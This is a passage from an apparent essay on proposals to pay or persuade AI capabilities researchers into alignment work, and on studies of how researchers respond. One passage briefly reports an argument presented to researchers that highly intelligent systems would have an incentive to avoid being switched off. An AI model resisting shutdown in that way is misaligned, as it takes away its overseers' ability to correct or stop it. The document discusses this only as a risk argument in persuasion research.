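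Another commenter feared that some researchers would retire, take a long break or care less about money afterwards. The commenter wouldn't mind if five did so, but thought 150 might be a bigger deal. Anyone who wants capabilities research to slow down has little reason to count this as a cost, except that it would remove people from the laboratories just as they had become useful for persuading colleagues. Recent experience suggests that a million dollars doesn't make most of a laboratory's staff leave. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion of stock by June 2026 (Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*), and Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees that September. Much larger fortunes may have a different effect. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked whether its newly rich staff would leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

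The offer also rewards people for having done the work that its supporters want to stop. One commenter joked that they had avoided AI for years for fear of hastening the apocalypse, and asked where their million was. Another compared the plan to paying slave owners to free their slaves, and considered that a poor strategy for an abolitionist.

Someone replied that Britain had done that, and that as far as they knew, historians considered it more successful than the American approach, which took a generation longer and involved a civil war. The joking commenter answered that Britain paid only after it had outlawed slavery and long after its navy had begun stopping slave ships. They wondered whether payment would have worked so well if the owners could have reinvested the money. Another commenter said that the Russian state paid to free the serfs but spoiled the scheme by making the serfs repay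 the debt. They added that in Ireland, a series of acts between 1870 and 1909 bought out big landowners and created a class of small ones.

The comparison fails at an important point, because an owner who is paid to free their slaves no longer has them, while a researcher who takes the million keeps their skills and can be back at work after three months. The commenter who brought up Russia and Ireland similarly argued that such schemes work when they buy property rights, and that researchers don't own knowledge in the same way. The offer buys time and attention, and the work that participants would return to is still legal.

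The bad incentive is probably small. If the funder drew up the list from past citations and made the offer only once, nobody could qualify by moving into AI afterwards. Someone might still move hoping for a second offer, but laboratories that pay $1 million every year already give people a much stronger reason to do so. The joking commenter supported the plan anyway, because they took the danger of extinction so seriously that they thought almost anything that might help was worth trying. Future incentives also matter less to someone who doubts that humanity will survive.

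### The billion dollars before and after FTX

The plan to spend a billion dollars dates from spring 2022, when effective altruists, who try to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, had a great deal of money and were looking for very large projects. The commenter who suggested starting with five researchers wanted partly to avoid draining "good-natured people like Sam Bankman-Fried", the founder of the exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, wiping out one of the two fortunes behind Not Relevant's $5 billion estimate.

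Colbourn had worked on his plan for a year and entered it in a competition for project ideas run by FTX's charitable fund. Before he thought of publishing it, he had also privately approached many people and organisations that could have run the scheme, but none of them took it on. He was about to publish when FTX failed, and he then felt it was "quite inappropriate" to talk about spending so much. By the time he published the plan in March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that a global moratorium on developing AGI was more urgent.

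By late 2026 money was no longer scarce. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company, which Fore estimates could be worth more than $100 billion. Riggs's offer would cost less than 1% of that. But if the founders funded it, researchers at rival companies might reasonably suspect that they were being paid to stop competing.

### Paying newcomers for research

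Later schemes have paid newcomers to work on alignment, but on a much smaller scale and for a different purpose. A commenter on Riggs's post had distinguished paying for research from paying to change the researcher's mind, and almost all of the money since then has paid for research.

Colbourn wanted to offer people like Tao, or anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team", about $5 million for a year's work. They would start with a two-week retreat and have access to alignment experts and an affiliation with a top university. He hoped they would find promising routes to a solution. Yudkowsky had already objected that nobody could get great alignment work by paying "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields". He argued that such people had made their names in fields where good results are quickly obvious, whereas in alignment neither they nor their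 funders could tell good work from bad. Colbourn conceded that this might be true but wanted to test it. Riggs doesn't need participants to produce good work, but he does need them to recognise that their work has failed, so only Yudkowsky's point about telling good work from bad applies to his offer.

In 2023 OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It offered academics, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI particularly wanted people who were "excited to work on alignment for the first time". That phrase attracts curious people rather than sceptics. OpenAI also told applicants that the problem was solvable and full of "low-hanging fruit", which is close to the opposite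 of what Riggs hoped to teach. A newcomer who won a grant and published a useful result would have learned that progress is possible.

The UK AI Security Institute's fund is larger, at more than £27 million (about $36 million), including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The whole fund is less than 4% of the cost of Riggs's offer. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, in subjects that include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). The fund brings in outsiders, but mostly from fields other than AI capabilities research, which Riggs wanted to influence.

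Neither funder's announcement mentions asking recipients for their views on alignment before and after the grant, and there appears to be no published evidence that either programme changed anyone's mind. Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley computer scientist who advises the British fund, says she believes solutions to alignment are necessary. Not Relevant wanted to buy a thousand statements much like hers, but nothing suggests that Goldwasser made hers because of a grant.

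Scott Aaronson, a well-known theorist of quantum computing, is the nearest thing to a convert in Colbourn's account. Aaronson had said that only an irresistible technical problem would draw him into alignment. Then some readers of his blog asked him what it would take, Jan Leike of OpenAI made him a serious offer, and he began working on it. He had known about alignment for years, so his work changed more than his beliefs did. Colbourn thought a good first step would be to ask the other people on his list what it would take for them.

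## Persuading researchers by conversation instead

In *Some (potentially) fundable AI Safety Ideas*, from March 2022, Riggs proposed persuading researchers by talking to them, a much cheaper plan than the billion-dollar one he proposed a month later. He wrote that convincing anyone to work on alignment was good, but convincing a capabilities researcher was "double good", since even someone who turned out to be bad at alignment would at least have stopped making AI more powerful.

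Riggs would first write a minimal set of core arguments, so people could send a colleague the link and discuss it over dinner. He would then practise on unconvinced effective altruists and Astral Codex Ten readers, asking each for an hour-long video call and telling them he was rehearsing a pitch. He also wanted to coach people who had friends in capabilities research but had never raised the subject with them. He admitted this might sound antisocial, but thought it stranger to believe a friend was helping to end the world and say nothing.

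His method was street epistemology, a style of conversation in which the questioner asks people how they came to a belief instead of arguing against it. The questioner asks for a precise statement of the belief, paraphrases it until the other person accepts the wording, and then asks why they are so confident. *Against Street Epistemology* calls this last stage a cross-examination and says its purpose is to find incoherence. That is a drawback with researchers, who may have good instincts about their field that they can't easily justify on the spot.

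In a later post, Riggs described trying the method on a friend who had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He asked what would convince the friend to work on alignment. The friend said there was nothing concrete to do. Riggs asked them to suppose there was, and the friend brought up pay. Supposing the pay was settled too, the friend doubted that they would enjoy the work. Eventually they said that even a perfect solution would change nothing, because one person in another country could ignore it and ruin everything.

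A list of core arguments would probably have missed that last objection. The conversation also gives a reason to doubt the billion-dollar offer, because the friend already thought alignment looked hopeless and gave this as a reason to stay away. News that a thousand famous researchers had failed might only have confirmed the decision.

Riggs planned up to five calls a week. After about 20 calls, he would start coaching others, who would practise first with him playing a sceptic, then with a volunteer, and then with a friend or colleague. Few people could already hold these conversations well. At Harvard, he reported, about 80 people had signed up for coffee with someone who worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), but only five people were competent to talk to them, and all five were very busy. Most of the 80 were presumably students, but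 Riggs hoped that whatever worked on them would also work on capabilities researchers.

### The undecided and the committed

Commenters on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* debated whether talking to researchers would work better than paying them. One imagined hiring a sceptic called Alice to judge the ELK entries alongside Paul Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. Alice might decide that ELK was hard, or that the other judges were "weirdly worried about edge cases that would never happen in reality".

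Another commenter was sure that Alice would decide the second if she had already thought about AI risk and formed an opinion. If she hadn't, the commenter thought the judging might persuade her, but also saw a "pretty decent chance" of convincing her through ten hours of honest debate that alignment deserved more investment.

Someone objected that one person would not have time to talk to the more than 10,000 AI researchers in the world. But about 50 people working full-time for a year could spend ten hours with each of them, and five people could do the same for Riggs's thousand. Half an hour a week with each participant in the offer would already come to six and a half hours over three months, so the debates would take only three and a half more hours per person and would save the billion dollars.

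A third commenter volunteered to talk for free, for an hour every evening, with any sceptic who promised to take the other side's ideas seriously. They expected one of the two to change the other's mind within three months. They had persuaded a couple of sceptical friends this way, although it had taken a decade. If the best people in alignment couldn't do the same, the commenter added, "Maybe we're just wrong." Conversation has the advantage of testing both sides' beliefs, whereas the offer tests only those of the capabilities researchers.

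One commenter had found it "totally doable" to convince people who had not yet taken a public position, but thought it impossible with someone like Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The volunteer read an article by LeCun and was surprised by how much they agreed. By the volunteer's account, LeCun accepted that superintelligent machines were possible and that intelligence and goals were separate, but saw no reason why a machine would want to dominate anyone. The volunteer thought LeCun had not considered what happens when people give such a machine the wrong goal and later want to change it.

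Another commenter had heard of someone who talked to LeCun and got him to agree with "very alignment-y things", but a couple of days later LeCun was back to talking like a capabilities researcher. The person who had spoken to him blamed his incentives and surroundings, which all favoured capabilities work. The story is second-hand, but it describes a problem that neither conversation nor the offer solves, because researchers who change their minds still return to the same workplace.

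### From friends to a whole field

Riggs's ideas soon inspired a far more ambitious plan by Peter S. Park, a behavioural scientist at Harvard whom Riggs had persuaded to collaborate. In April 2022, Park published a "grand strategy" for recruiting all capabilities researchers to work on safety until someone solved alignment. He wanted to expand one-to-one outreach, test different approaches in randomised trials, and have newcomers mentor later ones so that the movement would grow exponentially.

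Park also wanted to make safety research more prestigious than capabilities research. He compared the two to green energy and fossil fuels, and observed that oil companies pay well but aren't admired. He thought buying researchers away from rich companies might "hit a wall", whereas prestige might work without a large rise in pay.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter whom Park addressed as Max, probably Max Daniel, who has chaired a grant-making fund for effective altruism. Max noted that more than 10,000 people attended just one machine-learning conference, NeurIPS 2019, and that counting engineers would bring the field to hundreds of thousands. Max added that several prominent researchers had already spent probably dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Even if outreach worked, alignment could not absorb many recruits, because it lacked mentors and well-defined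 problems. Researchers might also find an organised campaign to change their minds weird or unethical, and some reckless listeners might decide to race towards AGI.

Max also doubted that it mattered much whether recruits came from capabilities research. Suppose that every doubling of effort in a field brings the same amount of progress. Ruthenis quotes a ratio of 49 to 1 between other AI research and safety research, so two of every 100 researchers would work on safety. Moving two more across would double the effort on safety, while the rest of the field would shrink from 98 to 96, a loss of only log₂(98/96), or about 0.03 doublings. Nearly all the benefit would come from safety's gain, and Riggs's "double good" would be about 1.03 times as good. It would then make sense to recruit whoever was easiest to persuade and good at the work, such as interested students.

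Riggs replied that his main targets were the fewer than 1,000 people driving general capabilities. This changes the calculation considerably. If 100 of those 1,000 joined 500 alignment researchers, alignment would gain 0.26 doublings and capabilities would lose 0.15, so the slowdown would be worth more than half as much as the extra research. He also said he would practise where the stakes were low before approaching anyone important. He had been "extremely disappointed" by the online debate between AI researchers that Max had cited as an example of failure. In his own guide, he would tell people to be kind, not to use metaphors as arguments and not to hold a debate with ten participants.

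Max accepted that a smaller target made the project more feasible and that nobody had tried as hard as possible, but was still more pessimistic than Riggs because the incentives hadn't changed and earlier attempts had failed. Max wanted any new attempt to begin by working out why the earlier ones had failed. Max also suggested waiting for events that would make researchers more willing to listen, such as an impressive advance, an accident or a famous scientist's endorsement, and Riggs liked this idea.

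### Reframing the problem for experts

Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* sorts ways of influencing the industry into five groups: direct appeals to researchers and their bosses, appeals to their other interests (such as pay or a more enjoyable culture), appeals to governments and the public, alignment research that already suits the industry's tastes, and attempts to change those tastes. Riggs's conversations are direct appeals. Ruthenis put the billion-dollar offer in the last group, along with an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Olah thought that once researchers understood part of a neural network, not understanding the rest would begin to bother them.

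Ruthenis expected direct appeals to be difficult, because most insiders had already heard of AI risk and dismissed it. He drew on a paper about changing public opinion, which distinguishes persuasion (giving people new beliefs) from framing (changing how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold). Persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well, while framing works better the more they know. A failed attempt at persuasion also makes the next one harder, because it leaves the listener better informed. He therefore advised working out why a particular researcher was unconvinced and making the case in that researcher's own vocabulary, without words like "AGI". The advice to avoid such words is now dated, because the heads of leading laboratories predict AGI in public.

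Koen Holtman, commenting on Ruthenis's post, suggested making the milder claim that more work is needed on reducing long-term AI risks, which many researchers and managers might accept even if they rejected Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. But Holtman warned that most people who agreed would not change careers, and that trying to win their agreement and get them to change careers at the same time by frightening them was "a losing strategy".

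John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned how much even complete success would achieve. He argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper and knowledge would keep spreading, so eventually "some hacker would build an unsafe AI in their basement". Convincing the industry would allow more time, but someone would still have to solve alignment. Ruthenis mostly agreed, and said he had meant that a convinced industry would take over this work from the small existing safety community.

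### What happened when people tried talking

Vael Gates, whom Riggs had been consulting, had just finished talking to 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) describes the calls, which took place in February and March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented two arguments to each researcher: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates and the researcher then discussed whether the arguments were valid.

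Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those followed up, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are impressive for a programme that needed less than 100 hours of talking. But they have weaknesses. The researchers were reporting on themselves, and Gates had no comparison group. The question also did not specify which way their beliefs had moved, so someone who came away less worried could have answered yes.

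Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be cited more and to work at higher-ranked universities, so the famous people on Riggs's list may be easier to convince than most. Those who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic. This gives no sign that earlier exposure had put them off, though sympathetic people may have read more about it. Researchers rarely worried about AGI unless they believed it would arrive at all. The best predictor of whether the conversation would have a lasting effect was whether researchers said, when asked at the end of the call, that they had changed their mind. Neither their timelines nor their initial sympathy predicted this.

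The interviews also support Holtman's point about careers. Only 13 of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer were potentially interested in working on alignment, even though Gates had tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments. The people who later did something new at work had not expressed this interest during their calls. Researchers mainly wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their existing work. A commenter on Ruthenis's post had explained that this matters for doctoral students because they need a finished paper within a year or two and could not count on getting one from AI safety.

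In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate written arguments and talks on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, highest. They disliked two essays that were popular among effective altruists, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Joe Carlsmith. They often complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and lacked empirical evidence.

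The study is better evidence about tone than about persuasion, because Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone became more concerned. The result seems to support Ruthenis's advice to speak the listener's language, but researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they contained little to object to. As readers of the study pointed out, the posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk.

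Gates later founded a nonprofit, Arkose, that turned the calls into a programme. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 machine-learning professionals, many of them authors it had picked as likely to benefit. Just over half gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone Arkose called, even if nobody else benefited. But Arkose's ambitions were modest. In an earlier funding appeal, it said it would count getting a professor involved one to three months sooner as a great outcome.

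Arkose put the cost of its calls at about $1,000 each on its Manifund fundraising page, so the fee Riggs proposed for one participant would have paid for about a thousand calls. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had applied to all the major funders of such work and received little or no explanation for the rejections. Arkose guessed that the funders might have feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off, a danger Max had described three years earlier.

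### When committed people argue for weeks

Longer conversations are not necessarily more persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The worried participants were experts in the subject and put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters rather than AI researchers, put it at 0.12%. In April and May 2023 the two sides worked together to find questions about the near future whose answers ought to change their minds.

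Neither side moved much towards the other, but 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that the two sides disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing.

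*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, similarly concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen and why, and much less about moral values. This should make the dispute easier to settle with evidence, but the early evidence has not shown whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions about several kinds of risk, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

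The participants in the adversarial collaboration were more like LeCun than like Alice before she formed an opinion. Weeks of good-faith discussion barely changed their views, while an hour with Gates appears to have affected half of a much less committed group. If that difference is real, Riggs would do better to seek out undecided researchers than the most respected ones.

### What AI researchers believe, and what changed two famous minds

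Many AI researchers already think the danger is substantial. The standard survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 researchers, and 1,321 of them answered one question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used these answers as its benchmark for researchers' views.

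The median answer is 50 times the risk at which Riggs would refuse to board a train, yet most of the researchers presumably kept working. Many researchers may therefore already believe in the risk without acting on it, and it isn't obvious that either a conversation about risk or three months of failure would change that.

People who attend events about AI risk give much higher figures. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event started. They were not a sample of AI researchers, and they had chosen to come. Anyone who practises on volunteers, as Riggs planned to, may be practising on people who are unusually easy to convince.

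The two most famous converts of 2023 were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. When Hinton left Google that May, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He also argued that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because many copies of one model can learn different things and immediately share what they learn.

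Bengio said he had realized from ChatGPT and its successor that human-level AI might be only years or a couple of decades away, and that he worried about the future of his children and grandchild. That year he put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Both men had already heard about the danger. Bengio had even taken part in the online debate that disappointed Riggs, though Riggs liked Bengio's contributions. By their own accounts, the main change was that the technology seemed closer, which fits both Gates's finding about timelines and Max's advice to wait for an impressive advance. LeCun, however, saw the same advance and remained sceptical.
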